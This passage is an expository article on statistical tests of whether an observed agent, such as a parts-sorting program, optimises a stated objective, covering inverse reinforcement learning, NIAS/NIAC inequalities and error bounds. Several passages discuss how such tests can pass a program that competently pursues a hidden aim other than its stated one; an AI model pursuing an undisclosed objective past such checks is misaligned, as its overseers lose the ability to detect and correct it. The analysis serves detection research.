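# Testing whether an observed agent is optimising a stated objective: inverse reinforcement learning with Type-I and Type-II error bounds

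## What is tested, and the two ways the verdict can be wrong

Inverse reinforcement learning infers which reward an agent was maximising from a record of what it did. The agent can be a person, an animal, a machine or a program. Most methods assume that the agent acts optimally and look only for the reward. A smaller line of work, with roots in the economics of consumer choice, examines whether any reward would make the behaviour optimal, and whether a particular claimed reward does. The record is finite and partly random, so the answer can be wrong in either direction, and the question calls for a statistical test with error rates.

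### Agent, observer and record

As an example, let the observed agent be a program that sorts machine parts into sound and faulty. It works in two environments, which differ in how serious a mistake is. In one, the parts go into toys and a mistake matters little. In the other, they go into aircraft and a mistake matters a great deal. The observer, called the "inverse learner" in the technical papers, knows each part's true condition (the state) and records the program's answer (the action). The observer's only data are a list of these state-action pairs for each environment.

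The observer wants to know the program's action policy, which is the probability of each answer given the true condition of the part, but can only estimate it from counts. This estimate, called the empirical policy, differs from the action policy by chance. For example, a program that catches 80% of faulty parts in the long run will quite often catch 76 or 84 of a given hundred faulty parts.

A reward gives each outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. A cost does the same with the sign reversed, and "objective" covers both. A policy is optimal for an objective if no other policy open to the agent has a higher expected return, which is the average total reward over a run of the task. A program with a blurred camera will misjudge many parts but may still do as well as possible with that camera, so counting its mistakes does not settle whether it is optimal.

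Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an observer who knows the true state and the agent's final action, but not what the agent saw before acting or how reliable its sensors are. This observer cannot list every policy the agent might have followed, so it can only check whether each strategy the agent used did at least as well in its own environment as the agent's other strategies would have done there. This is a narrower sense of "optimal" than the textbook one. In the journal version, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2023) write that the observer can at best identify optimality with respect to the observed strategies.

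In reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward signal and learns, by trial and error, a policy with a high return. In optimal control, the older engineering counterpart, an engineer starts with a mathematical model of the system (the "plant") and a cost, and computes the control law that minimises the cost. A control law is a rule that maps the system's state to a control input. Each of these forward problems has an inverse, and people use the names "inverse reinforcement learning" and "inverse optimal control" more or less interchangeably. Course notes from the University of Washington argue that "inverse optimal control" is more accurate, because work on learning from demonstrations usually treats the plant as known and only the reward as unknown, while in reinforcement learning the plant is unknown too.

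### Where the question comes from

Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, started from an optimal policy and its constraints and recovered, in some simple cases, the criterion that leads to it. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed the harder problem of finding every performance index for which a given control law is optimal. There may be none, so he needed a test for whether any exist. His test covers linear systems with constant coefficients, one control input and a quadratic loss, a cost that grows with the squares of the deviation and the control effort. A stable control law for such a system is optimal if and only if the absolute value of its return difference is at least one at every frequency. The return difference is one plus the gain of a signal going once round the feedback loop. Engineers already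 knew it as a measure of how well feedback suppresses the effects of variations in components.

That condition doesn't contain a cost, so an engineer can plot one curve for a hand-tuned controller and learn whether some quadratic cost would have led to the same design. In *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, Obermayer and Muckler applied the idea to human operators, for whom nobody had written down a cost.

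Economists asked a similar question about consumers, which is whether someone maximising a fixed utility function (the economist's term for a reward) could have made a given set of purchases at given prices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) traces this approach, called revealed preference, to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1938. The decisive step came in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (Afriat, 1964), published as a journal article in 1967. According to *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'* (Polisson and Renou, 2016), Afriat was the first to establish conditions on a finite set of purchases that are both necessary and sufficient for some utility function to explain them. Kalman assumed that the engineer knows the whole control law, whereas Afriat's conditions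 need only a list of purchases and prices, which is much closer to what an observer of a real agent has.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, brought the problem into machine learning. They set it in a Markov decision process, the standard model in which an agent moves between states and each action affects the probability of each next state. One of their three algorithms works from a finite set of observed trajectories. But they define the task as extracting a reward from "observed, optimal behavior", so they assume optimality instead of testing it. They were concerned instead that far too many rewards fit the behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace this concern to Stuart Russell, who observed in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward.

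Much of the later literature also assumes that the agent is optimising. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy return to the older approach of first testing whether the agent's actions are consistent with optimality. They check whether a set of inequalities (known as NIAS and NIAC) has a solution, and estimate costs only if it does.

### Some objective, or the stated one

Two claims hide in the sentence "the agent is optimal", and writers often run them together.

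- Hypothesis (a): some objective in an allowed class explains the record.
- Hypothesis (b): one stated objective, with every number in it fixed in advance, explains the record.

Kalman, Afriat, and Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy all test hypothesis (a). *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018) isolates it as the "existence" part of Kalman's problem: find the conditions on the system and the control law under which the law is optimal for some cost of a given form. Hypothesis (b) needs a different kind of check. The most direct is to measure regret, the gap between the best return achievable under the stated reward and the return the agent achieved.

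How much it means to pass a test of hypothesis (a) depends on how many rewards the "allowed class" excludes. If it excludes none, every policy passes, because every policy is optimal under a constant reward. Krishnamurthy rules out constant rewards by requiring a utility that rises with each good. Even so, a shopper with only one good to buy cannot fail the test, since spending the whole budget on it is the best choice under every such utility. In games between several players, he notes, the conditions for equilibrium play can be so loose that every dataset meets them, so he tests for a special class of games that some data could refute. Control theorists also restrict the class. *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* (2024), for example, defines inverse optimality as the study of whether a feedback law is optimal for certain "meaningful" cost functionals.

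If no objective in the class fits, then the stated objective does not fit either, provided that it belongs to the class. But finding that some objective fits does not show that the stated one does. Suppose the makers of the sorting program state that it weighs missed faults and false alarms equally, but it actually treats rejecting a sound part as ten times worse than releasing a faulty one. If it pursues that aim well in both environments, hypothesis (a) is true but hypothesis (b) is false.

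### The two errors

A statistical test looks for evidence against a default claim, called the null hypothesis. Here the null hypothesis is that the agent is optimal, in the sense of (a) or of (b), and the alternative is that it is not. A false rejection (a Type-I error) declares an optimal agent not optimal. This happens when sampling noise makes the observed counts violate a condition that the agent's true policy satisfies. A false acceptance (a Type-II error) declares a non-optimal agent optimal. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects a non-optimal agent, which is one minus the false acceptance rate.

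The false acceptance rate needs more care than the false rejection rate because an agent can be non-optimal in many ways. A program that answers at random is easy to detect, but detecting one that is slightly less careful with aircraft parts than with toy parts may take thousands of observations. A false acceptance rate of 20% applies either to a particular kind of non-optimal agent or to an average over several kinds, and readers can learn little from the figure unless they know which kinds it covers.

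Many tests use a p-value, which is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a record at least as unfavourable to it as the one observed. The observer chooses a significance level in advance, often 5%, and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below it. This keeps the false rejection rate at or below that level. Krishnamurthy builds such a test for actions that the observer measures with noise. He computes how far the optimality inequalities must be loosened before the noisy record satisfies them, and then the probability that noise alone could account for that much loosening. A large p-value does not prove optimality, because it can also come from a record too short to provide evidence against it.

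The basic test in Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy accepts if the inequalities have a solution for the empirical policy and rejects otherwise. It has no threshold to set, so the observer has to bound both error rates from the size of the record and how close the record is to the boundary between acceptance and rejection.

Which error is worse depends on what the observer fears. If the fear is that the program pursues an aim other than the stated one, false acceptance is worse, because nobody investigates further and the program stays in use. After a false rejection, somebody examines a blameless program, collects more data and perhaps delays its use, but a longer record will tend to clear it. The usual conventions don't suit this observer, because they cap the rate of false rejections but not of false acceptances. They suit a researcher who finds the null hypothesis uninteresting, whereas here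 it is the reassuring answer. A test that passes every agent has a false rejection rate of zero but detects nothing, and a test with a 5% cap and only a handful of observations is not much better. Where the observer can influence the agent's surroundings, Krishnamurthy proposes choosing them to make false acceptances as rare as possible while keeping the cap on false rejections.

This reasoning assumes a test of the stated objective. In a test of hypothesis (a), it is correct to accept a program that competently pursues a hidden aim, so lowering the error rates cannot expose that program.

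### Error rates and wrong verdicts

A false acceptance rate of 20% means that 20% of non-optimal agents pass the test. The share of passing agents that are non-optimal is a different quantity, which also depends on how common non-optimal agents are among those tested.

Take 1,000 agents, a false rejection rate of 5% and a false acceptance rate of 20%. If half the agents are optimal, 475 of those 500 pass, and so do 100 of the 500 others. Of the 575 passes, 100 are wrong, or 17%. The same test gives very different figures for other mixtures:

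| Non-optimal agents in 1,000 | Optimal agents that pass | Non-optimal agents that pass | Share of passes that are wrong | Share of rejections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 855 | 20 | 2.3% | 36% |
| 500 | 475 | 100 | 17% | 5.9% |
| 900 | 95 | 180 | 65% | 0.7% |

In general, with $q$ for the share of optimal agents, $\alpha$ for the false rejection rate and $\beta$ for the false acceptance rate, Bayes' rule gives

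$$P(\text{not optimal} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{(1-q)\,\beta}{(1-q)\,\beta + q\,(1-\alpha)}.$$

The formula also shows that the share of passes that are wrong depends much more on the false acceptance rate than on the false rejection rate. With half the agents optimal, cutting false rejections from 5% to zero lowers that share only from 17.4% to 16.7%. Getting it down to 1% requires a false acceptance rate of about 1%.

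Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy distinguish the Type-I and Type-II errors from "posterior" errors, which are the probability that the agent is optimal given that it failed the test, and the probability that it is not optimal given that it passed. To compute the posterior errors, they need a prior probability that the agent is optimal. They set it at one half and note that other values are easy to use.

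With a single agent there is no population to count, so the starting probability is the observer's judgement. If two people see the same record pass the same test, with the error rates above, they can still disagree about how far to trust the result. Someone who began by thinking the program nine times as likely to be optimal as not should put the chance that the pass is mistaken at 2.3%, while someone who began with the reverse odds should put it at 65%.

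## Exact conditions for optimality when behaviour is fully known

Suppose the observer has watched the sorting program long enough to know exactly how often it calls sound parts sound and faulty parts faulty. The observer can then use algebra to decide whether the program could be optimal. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy reduce the question to two families of inequalities, NIAS and NIAC, for any agent that gathers evidence at a cost and then commits to an answer.

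### An agent that looks, pays and stops

The agent is Bayesian, meaning that it holds a probability for each possible state and revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. Each trial begins with a random draw of the true state $x$ from a distribution $\pi_0$, which the agent knows. The agent makes a noisy observation, updates its belief and chooses whether to go on. Going on costs something and brings another observation. If the agent stops, it picks an action $a$ from a finite list and incurs a stopping cost $s_m(x,a)$, which depends on the true state, the action and the environment $m$. A strategy $\mu$ settles both when to stop and what to do then. Its expected total cost is

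$$J(\mu, s_m) = G(\mu, s_m) + C(\mu),$$

where $G$ is the expected stopping cost and $C$ the expected cost of the observations. For the sorting program, an observation is a photograph of the part, $C$ is the expense of taking photographs and $G$ is the harm from wrong labels.

Only the stopping costs differ between environments. The sensor, the observation cost and the initial probabilities must be the same in all of them. If the camera over the aircraft line had a scratched lens, the program could make more mistakes there even while behaving optimally, and comparing the two lines would be misleading. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy note that their inequalities cannot detect such a difference. Allowing for it requires a further assumption about the observation cost, for example that it is proportional to the uncertainty removed.

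The observer knows the prior $\pi_0$ and the action policy $p_m(a|x)$ in at least two environments, but not when the agent stopped. It can apply Bayes' rule to obtain the "revealed posterior" $p_m(x|a)$, the probability of each state given the agent's action. If 80% of the parts that the program calls faulty really are faulty, the revealed posterior for the faulty state given that answer is 0.8.

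### The inequalities

NIAS (No Improving Action Switches) applies within one environment. For every action $a$ that the agent uses and every alternative $b$,

$$\sum_x p_m(x|a)\,\bigl[s_m(x,a)-s_m(x,b)\bigr] \le 0 .$$

In words, replacing $a$ with $b$ on every occasion the agent chose $a$ would not have lowered the expected cost.

NIAC (No Improving Action Cycles) compares environments, so it needs the cost of using environment $n$'s strategy in environment $m$. The observer treats the answers that the agent gave in $n$ as advice, and supposes that someone in $m$ receives this advice and takes the cheapest action in the light of it:

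$$\tilde G_{n,m} = \sum_a p_n(a)\,\min_b \sum_x p_n(x|a)\, s_m(x,b).$$

For every cycle of environments $m_1, m_2, \dots, m_k$, with $m_{k+1}=m_1$, NIAC is the condition

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \tilde G_{m_i,m_i} \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{k} \tilde G_{m_{i+1},m_i}.$$

If each environment in the cycle took over the strategy of the next one, the total stopping cost would not fall. (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy use this form in their proof. The formula displayed in their main text has a minimum where the argument needs a maximum.)

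Their theorem is that some set of stopping costs satisfies NIAS and NIAC if and only if the action policies are consistent with optimal stopping. The result comes from economics, where Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, asked how far apparent mistakes reflect a sensible trade-off between the cost of information and its benefits, and characterised every pattern of mistakes that such a trade-off could produce. In economics the A in NIAC stands for "attention", because the agent chooses how closely to look. Caplin and Dean had already noted in the 2014 working paper that the test covers sequential processing of signals and search.

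Checking every cycle soon becomes laborious. With 20 environments there are more than a million subsets to go through. Krishnamurthy restates NIAC in pairs by adding one unknown number $C_m$ for each environment, which stands for what the agent spent on observing there:

$$\tilde G_{m,m} + C_m \le \tilde G_{n,m} + C_n \quad \text{for all } m, n.$$

Numbers $C_m$ that satisfy these inequalities exist exactly when every cycle satisfies NIAC. With $X$ states, $A$ actions and $M$ environments, there are $M(XA+1)$ unknowns and $M^2+M(A^2-A-1)$ inequalities, which gives ten unknowns and six inequalities for the sorting program. The inequalities are convex, so standard software can find a solution or establish that none exists. The observer does not need to compute the agent's best strategy, which is generally very hard.

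### The sorting program in numbers

Suppose half the parts are sound and half are faulty. A correct label has zero loss, and a wrong label has loss $L_1$ on the toy line (environment 1) and $L_2$ on the aircraft line (environment 2), whether the part is sound or faulty. The stated losses are $L_1=2$ and $L_2=6$. The program correctly labels a proportion $q_1$ of toy parts and $q_2$ of aircraft parts. Each proportion is at least one half and is the same for sound and faulty parts.

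NIAS holds at once. When the program gives an answer in environment $m$, the expected cost is $(1-q_m)L_m$, and the opposite answer would cost $q_m L_m$, which is no less. There is only one cycle to check for NIAC, the exchange of the two strategies:

$$L_1(1-q_1)+L_2(1-q_2) \le L_1(1-q_2)+L_2(1-q_1),$$

which simplifies to

$$(L_2-L_1)(q_2-q_1)\ge 0 .$$

To be optimal, the program must be at least as accurate where mistakes cost more. Suppose it gets 90% of toy parts right but only 80% of aircraft parts. Its total stopping cost is $2\times0.1+6\times0.2=1.4$. If it swapped the two strategies, that total would fall to $2\times0.2+6\times0.1=1.0$, and the total cost of photographs would not change, because it would still use the same two strategies. The program therefore cannot be optimal for the stated costs.

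That settles hypothesis (b), the claim about one stated objective. Under hypothesis (a) the observer may choose the costs, and the behaviour is consistent with optimality for any pair with $L_1$ larger than $L_2$, as one would expect from a program that gives more weight to toys. With $L_1=6$ and $L_2=2$, for example, the strategies in use cost 1.0 and the exchange would cost 1.4.

### Why the inequalities are exact

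The proof has to show that an optimal agent always satisfies the inequalities (necessity) and that, whenever the inequalities have a solution, some optimal agent would behave as observed (sufficiency).

The expected stopping cost depends only on the agent's belief when it stops, so Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy first replace the sequence of observations with a single fictitious observation that produces this belief. The stopping problem then has the same form as Caplin and Dean's problem.

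NIAS follows by averaging. Whenever an optimal agent chooses $a$, the expected cost of $a$ under its belief is no higher than that of $b$. This inequality still holds when the observer averages over all the beliefs at which the agent chooses $a$, and the average of those beliefs is the revealed posterior $p_m(x|a)$.

For NIAC, start from what optimality implies for any two environments:

$$G(\mu_m,s_m)+C(\mu_m)\le G(\mu_n,s_m)+C(\mu_n).$$

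When these inequalities are added around a cycle, each observation cost appears once on each side and cancels, so the observer doesn't need to know any of them. Only stopping costs remain, but the terms on the right depend on the agent's private beliefs, which the observer can't see. A program may call two parts faulty after assigning a 99% probability of a fault to one and 60% to the other, so its answers contain less information than its beliefs.

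Blackwell's theorem closes this gap. If one source of information is a blurred version of another, nobody can reach a lower expected cost with the blurred one. So $\tilde G_{n,m}$, computed by the observer from the answers alone, is at least as large as the true $G(\mu_n,s_m)$. The two are equal when $n=m$, because an optimal agent's actions already minimise expected cost given its beliefs. Replacing the true quantities with the computed ones therefore leaves the left side of the summed inequality unchanged and can only raise the right side.

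Sufficiency is harder to prove because the proof must construct observation costs that were never recorded. Caplin and Dean treat strategies as goods and environments as buyers, with one strategy assigned to each buyer. NIAC guarantees that no reassignment of strategies increases total utility, so the observed assignment solves an optimal assignment problem of the kind Koopmans and Beckmann analysed in 1957. Every such solution has shadow prices at which no buyer would do better with a different good, and these prices serve as the missing observation costs.

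In the sorting example, let $d$ be the extra cost of the 90% accurate strategy over the 80% one. Suppose a program has 80% accuracy on toys and 90% on aircraft parts. The 80% strategy is optimal for toys only if $d$ is at least $2\times0.1=0.2$, and the 90% strategy is optimal for aircraft parts only if $d$ is at most $6\times0.1=0.6$. Any $d$ from 0.2 to 0.6 therefore explains the behaviour. If the accuracies are reversed, $d$ must be at most 0.2 for toys and at least 0.6 for aircraft parts, so no value of $d$ explains the behaviour.

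The costs cover only strategies that the agent used. Caplin and Dean assign an infinite cost to every other way of gathering information. They also show that a better-behaved cost function would do as well, one in which gathering no information costs nothing, more information never costs less, and choosing at random between two strategies costs no more than the average of the two. The same behaviour passes the test with or without these requirements, so no amount of data of this kind could refute them.

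### What "optimal" means when few strategies are visible

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy distinguish relative optimality, in which the agent's strategies are compared only with one another, from absolute optimality, in which no possible strategy has a lower cost. Both require the agent's final action to have the lowest cost given its belief when it stops.

An example shows the gap. Let each photograph point to the right answer with probability 0.8 and cost 0.1, and let the observer know that price. On the toy line, the program takes one photograph. On the aircraft line it always takes three and goes with the majority, which makes it right 89.6% of the time. With the stated costs of 2 and 6 for an error, the totals are:

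| Strategy | Cost on the toy line | Cost on the aircraft line |
|---|---|---|
| One photograph | 0.500 | 1.300 |
| Always three photographs | 0.508 | 0.924 |
| Two photographs, and a third only if they disagree | 0.440 | 0.856 |

The program passes because it uses the cheaper of its own two strategies on each line. But when the first two photographs agree, it still pays for the third, which cannot change the majority. The strategy in the last row gives exactly the same answers for less, but the observer never sees it because the program never uses it.

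Oddly, the verdict becomes grander if the observer knows less. When the cost of observing is unknown, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy can construct one that turns relative optimality into absolute optimality. They give every strategy $\mu$, used or not, the cost

$$\hat C(\mu)=\max_m \bigl\{C_m+\tilde G_{m,m}-\tilde G(\mu,s_m)\bigr\},$$

where $\tilde G(\mu,s_m)$ is the stopping cost of $\mu$ in environment $m$, computed from its answers alone. Adding $\tilde G(\mu,s_m)$ to both sides shows that no strategy can cost less in environment $m$ than $\tilde G_{m,m}+C_m$, which is what the agent's own strategy costs. (The construction assumes that the agent, when it stops, knows no more than its action reveals.) But $\hat C$ depends only on the answers that a strategy produces, so it gives the wasteful rule and the thrifty one the same price. The waste has not gone away. The observer has merely chosen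 a price list on which it doesn't appear.

When the observer knows the form of the observation cost, this freedom can disappear. For example, if the cost is the average number of observations, the construction fails, and the observer can establish at most relative optimality.

A single environment cannot test for optimality because, as Krishnamurthy notes, the conditions then hold for any cost of gathering information. A program that gets 70% of parts right may do so because greater accuracy would not justify the cost of gathering more information, and this explanation cannot be tested without a second environment.

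### Free costs make the test empty

Some stopping costs make every agent look optimal, just as a constant reward makes every policy optimal. Suppose the cost depends on the part but not on the label, so that $s_m(x,a)=s_m(x)$. Then every difference in NIAS is zero, and the two sides of NIAC are equal because $\tilde G_{n,m}$ is the same for every strategy $n$. These costs satisfy every inequality for every possible action policy, so a test that allows them never rejects an agent. Requiring the costs to differ between environments does not exclude them, since a constant cost of 1 on one line and 2 on the other meets that requirement.

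To rule out costs that ignore the action, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy require the left side of each inequality to be at most $-\varepsilon$, for some positive margin $\varepsilon$, instead of at most zero. Such costs make the left side exactly zero, so they fail. (Elsewhere in the paper the condition has $+\varepsilon$, which would loosen the inequalities and admit these costs again. This looks like a slip, because the paper's analysis of YouTube data uses the minus sign.) The size of $\varepsilon$ has no meaning by itself, because multiplying all costs by 100 also multiplies the margin by 100. The observer has to cap or normalise the costs before comparing margins.

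The margin removes the constant costs but does not give the test much power. The program that is careless with aircraft parts still passes comfortably, with $L_1=6$ and $L_2=2$. The margin can also reject faultless agents. A program that labels every part correctly after one photograph on both lines has no reason to behave differently between them. Exchanging its strategies therefore changes nothing, so the two sides of NIAC are equal and the program fails.

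One of Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy's own formulas shows how little the free-cost test can exclude. They consider an agent whose observation cost is $\lambda$ times the uncertainty that it removes, measured by entropy, and derive how such an agent's action policy depends on its stopping costs. Read backwards, the formula yields stopping costs for any action policy in which every action has some chance in every state, namely

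$$s_m(x,a)=-\lambda\ln\frac{p_m(a|x)}{p_m(a)},$$

plus a constant for each state if the observer wants no negative costs. The policy is then exactly optimal, and in the absolute sense. For the sorting program, the implied cost of an error is $\lambda\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, which comes to $2.2\lambda$ on the toy line and $1.4\lambda$ on the aircraft line for accuracies of 90% and 80%. These costs are not degenerate in the least. They just say that toys matter more.

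The inequalities can rule out behaviour only when the observer has outside knowledge of the costs. Caplin and Dean's theorem takes the agent's utility as given and leaves only the cost of information free, which suits an experiment in which the experimenter sets the payoffs. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy also leave the stopping costs free, so any behaviour can pass the test. Partial knowledge of the costs can be enough to make the test informative again. An observer who knows only that an error on an aircraft part costs more than one on a toy can reject every program with $q_2$ below $q_1$. Without a restriction of this kind, a pass is no evidence that the agent is optimising. The statistical test that Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy define for finite records of general stopping problems uses the inequalities without the margin, so on a literal reading it accepts every record.

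### Two cases with a built-in scale

In two special kinds of stopping problem, the observer has information that excludes the trivial costs without a margin.

In sequential hypothesis testing, the agent receives a stream of independent observations, each at the same cost, and has to decide which of two hypotheses produced them. The best strategy is to continue while the belief lies between two thresholds and stop once it crosses either one. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy let the observer record how long the agent takes. The average stopping time equals the expected observation cost $C_m$ when the cost of one observation is set to 1. The pairwise inequalities keep their form, but the $C_m$ are now data instead of unknowns. Correct answers have zero cost, and errors must have a positive cost.

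Suppose the earlier program, with 90% accuracy on toys and 80% on aircraft parts, takes an average of five photographs for a toy part and four for an aircraft part. The inequalities reduce to $0.1L_2\le 5-4\le 0.1L_1$. Error costs of at least 10 photographs for toys and at most 10 for aircraft parts satisfy them, so the program still passes as optimal for an objective that puts toys first. If the times are reversed, with four photographs for toys and five for aircraft parts, the condition on the aircraft line becomes $0.1L_2\le -1$, which no positive cost can meet. The program now takes more photographs of aircraft parts and gets worse results, so it could do better there by using its toy strategy. A test that includes stopping times can therefore detect waste, but it still passes a program with misplaced priorities.

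This version assumes that the agent always stops with a belief strong enough to make its answer the lowest-cost one under any environment's costs, which the observer cannot check. If the assumption is false, an optimal agent still passes, by Blackwell's theorem, but the observer may overestimate the cost of using one environment's strategy in another and so accept an agent that is not even relatively optimal. When an agent fails, the smallest amount by which the observer must relax the inequalities to obtain a solution is a lower bound on how far the agent's expected cost exceeds the best possible.

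The other case is search. An agent looks for a fixed target in one of several locations, pays $l_m(a)$ for each look at location $a$, and may miss the target even when looking in the right place. It stops when it finds the target, so there is no final answer to choose and NIAS plays no part. The best policy is always to look where the probability of finding the target, divided by the cost of looking, is highest. The observer needs only $g_m(a,x)$, the average number of looks at location $a$ when the target is at $x$, and not the order of the looks. Since the expected cost is a sum of looks times prices, the condition is linear:

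$$\sum_{x,a}\pi_0(x)\,\bigl[g_m(a,x)-g_n(a,x)\bigr]\,l_m(a)\le 0 \quad\text{for all } m\ne n.$$

Zero costs would satisfy this trivially. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy exclude them by setting the cost of the first location to 1 in every environment. Nothing is lost, because the best order of search depends only on the ratios of the costs. The test can now fail. If an agent looks at every location more often in one environment than in another, no positive costs can make the longer search the cheaper one. (The theorem as printed has a strict inequality, but the proof delivers the weak one given here. The difference matters for an agent that searches identically in two environments, which only the weak version accepts.)

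### Simulations with known costs

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy tried both special cases on simulated agents. Every agent was optimal by construction, so the simulations are evidence of how well the method recovers costs, but not of how often it would detect an agent that is not optimal.

The hypothesis-testing simulation used three environments, in which the costs of the two kinds of error were (2, 2.5), (4, 3) and (6, 6), in units of the cost of one observation. The action policies and average stopping times were estimated from 100,000 trials. The true costs lay inside the feasible set, the set of all costs that satisfy the inequalities. The theorem guarantees this for an exactly known policy, so the simulation shows only that estimates from 100,000 trials were accurate enough. The feasible set also contained many other costs that explained the behaviour equally well. A search simulation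 with three locations, three environments and a million trials had the same outcome.

In a larger simulation, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy computed a single estimate of the error costs instead of a set. The simulation had four hypotheses, 100 environments with error costs drawn at random between 4 and 10, and 10 million trials. They chose the costs that satisfied the inequalities by the largest total margin, minus a penalty on large costs. They measured the error as the distance between estimated and true costs, divided by the size of the true costs. The smallest error was 0.042, which they describe as up to 95% accuracy. Guessing 7 for every cost would give an error of about 0.24, so the method extracted a good deal of information from the behaviour. But 0.042 is the best result over a range of penalty weights, and they could identify it only because they knew the true costs. An observer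 of a real agent would have to choose the weight some other way, and a bad choice could give a much larger error, since the error rose sharply once the weight passed about 75.

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy also compared the new method, without the penalty, with two earlier algorithms by Choi and Kim, which require the reliability of the agent's sensor as an input. In four simulated environments, the earlier algorithms had about 27% lower error than the new method when given the correct sensor model. When they were given a wrong one, the new method had about 60% lower error.

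## How a finite record leads to error bounds

When the record is finite, observed frequencies can differ from the true probabilities by enough to reverse the result of the inequality test. In Theorem 4 of their 2020 preprint, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy bound the probability of this error by comparing the record's distance from the nearest record with the opposite result to how far observed frequencies typically deviate from the true probabilities.

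### Counts in place of probabilities

The observer sorts the trials into cells, one for each combination of a state $x$ and an environment $m$. The sorting program has four cells: sound toy parts, faulty toy parts, sound aircraft parts and faulty aircraft parts. If a cell holds $K_{x,m}$ trials, the empirical policy is

$$\hat p_m(a|x)=\frac{\text{trials in the cell that ended in action } a}{K_{x,m}} .$$

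The trials in a cell must be independent and the policy must stay the same throughout, so the test does not apply to a program that improves with practice. The observer runs the test with $\hat p$ in place of the true policy, and the record passes if NIAS and NIAC have a solution. $H_0$ is the null hypothesis that the agent is optimal, and $H_1$ is the alternative.

The preprint attaches four error probabilities to this test:

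$$\alpha=P(\text{fail}\mid H_0),\quad \beta=P(\text{pass}\mid H_1),\quad \bar\alpha=P(H_0\mid \text{fail}),\quad \bar\beta=P(H_1\mid \text{pass}).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the false rejection rate and $\beta$ the false acceptance rate, while $\bar\alpha$ and $\bar\beta$ are the posterior errors. Given an even prior on optimality, Bayes' rule links them:

$$\bar\alpha=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+1-\beta},\qquad \bar\beta=\frac{\beta}{\beta+1-\alpha}.$$

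Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy bound the posterior errors first and then convert. Since the denominator of $\bar\alpha$ is at most $1+\alpha$, it follows that $\alpha\le\bar\alpha/(1-\bar\alpha)$, and in the same way $\beta\le\bar\beta/(1-\bar\beta)$. A posterior error of at most 5% therefore means a false rejection rate of at most 5.3%. (The preprint pairs $\alpha$ with $\bar\beta$ and $\beta$ with $\bar\alpha$. That contradicts its own definitions and looks like a slip.)

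### The distance to the opposite verdict

Some records pass easily and others only just. To measure this, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy define two minimum perturbations. For a failing record, $\varepsilon_1$ is the smallest change that would make it pass:

$$\varepsilon_1=\min_{p'}\sum_{m,x,a}\bigl(\hat p_m(a|x)-p'_m(a|x)\bigr)^2\quad\text{such that } p' \text{ passes.}$$

For a passing record, $\varepsilon_2$ is the smallest change that would make it fail, given by the same formula with "fails" in place of "passes". At most one of the two is positive, because a record needs no change to get the result it already has. Both are zero for a record exactly on the boundary.

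Every record passes when the costs are unconstrained, so this example uses the stated losses of 2 for toys and 6 for aircraft parts. Under these losses, the program passes if it is at least as accurate on aircraft parts as on toys. Suppose the record shows 90% accuracy on toys and 80% on aircraft parts, for sound and faulty parts alike. The smallest change that makes it pass moves all the accuracies to 85%. Each of the four cells contains two probabilities, for the right and wrong answers, and all eight change by 0.05, so $\varepsilon_1=8\times0.05^2=0.02$. In general, a gap of $\Delta$ between the two accuracies gives a minimum perturbation of $2\Delta^2$. If the accuracies are reversed, the record passes with $\varepsilon_2=0.02$.

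Now suppose that a record passes with $\varepsilon_2=0.02$. Every policy closer to the record than that also passes. If the true policy is one of them, the agent satisfies the inequalities and the verdict is correct. The verdict can be wrong only if the counts have strayed from the true policy by a summed squared distance of at least 0.02. This gives

$$\bar\beta\le P\Bigl(\sum_{m,x,a}(\hat p_m(a|x)-p_m(a|x))^2\ge\varepsilon_2\Bigr),$$

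and the corresponding statement holds for $\bar\alpha$ and $\varepsilon_1$. The argument treats the minimum perturbation as a number fixed in advance, although the observer computes it from the same random record, and it is a separate question whether the stated error rates survive that.

### How far the counts can stray

The remaining task is to bound the probability of a large deviation without knowing the true policy. Within one cell, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy use the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality. It concerns the cumulative distribution $F$, which for actions listed in some fixed order is the probability of a given action or an earlier one. If $\hat F$ is the same curve computed from $K$ independent trials, then

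$$P\Bigl(\max_a|\hat F(a)-F(a)|>d\Bigr)\le 2e^{-2Kd^2}.$$

The inequality holds for every distribution, so the observer can use it without knowing anything about the agent. Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved it in 1956 with an unspecified constant in front of the exponential, and Pascal Massart showed in 1990 that the constant can be 2.

*Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) presents the inequality as a band around the observed curve that contains the whole true curve with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $K$ trials, the band extends $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2K}$ above and below the observed curve, which at 95% confidence is 0.043 for 1,000 trials and 0.14 for 100. The sorting program has only two possible answers, so the curve has a single height to estimate, and the inequality bounds the error in the accuracy measured in one cell. An accuracy measured on 1,000 parts is within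 4.3 percentage points of the true accuracy at least 95% of the time.

It is not obvious that one bound can cover every point of the curve at once. *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (2024) does it by reading the curve from its upper end downwards. At each point $t$, the proof forms a quantity from the true and observed heights,

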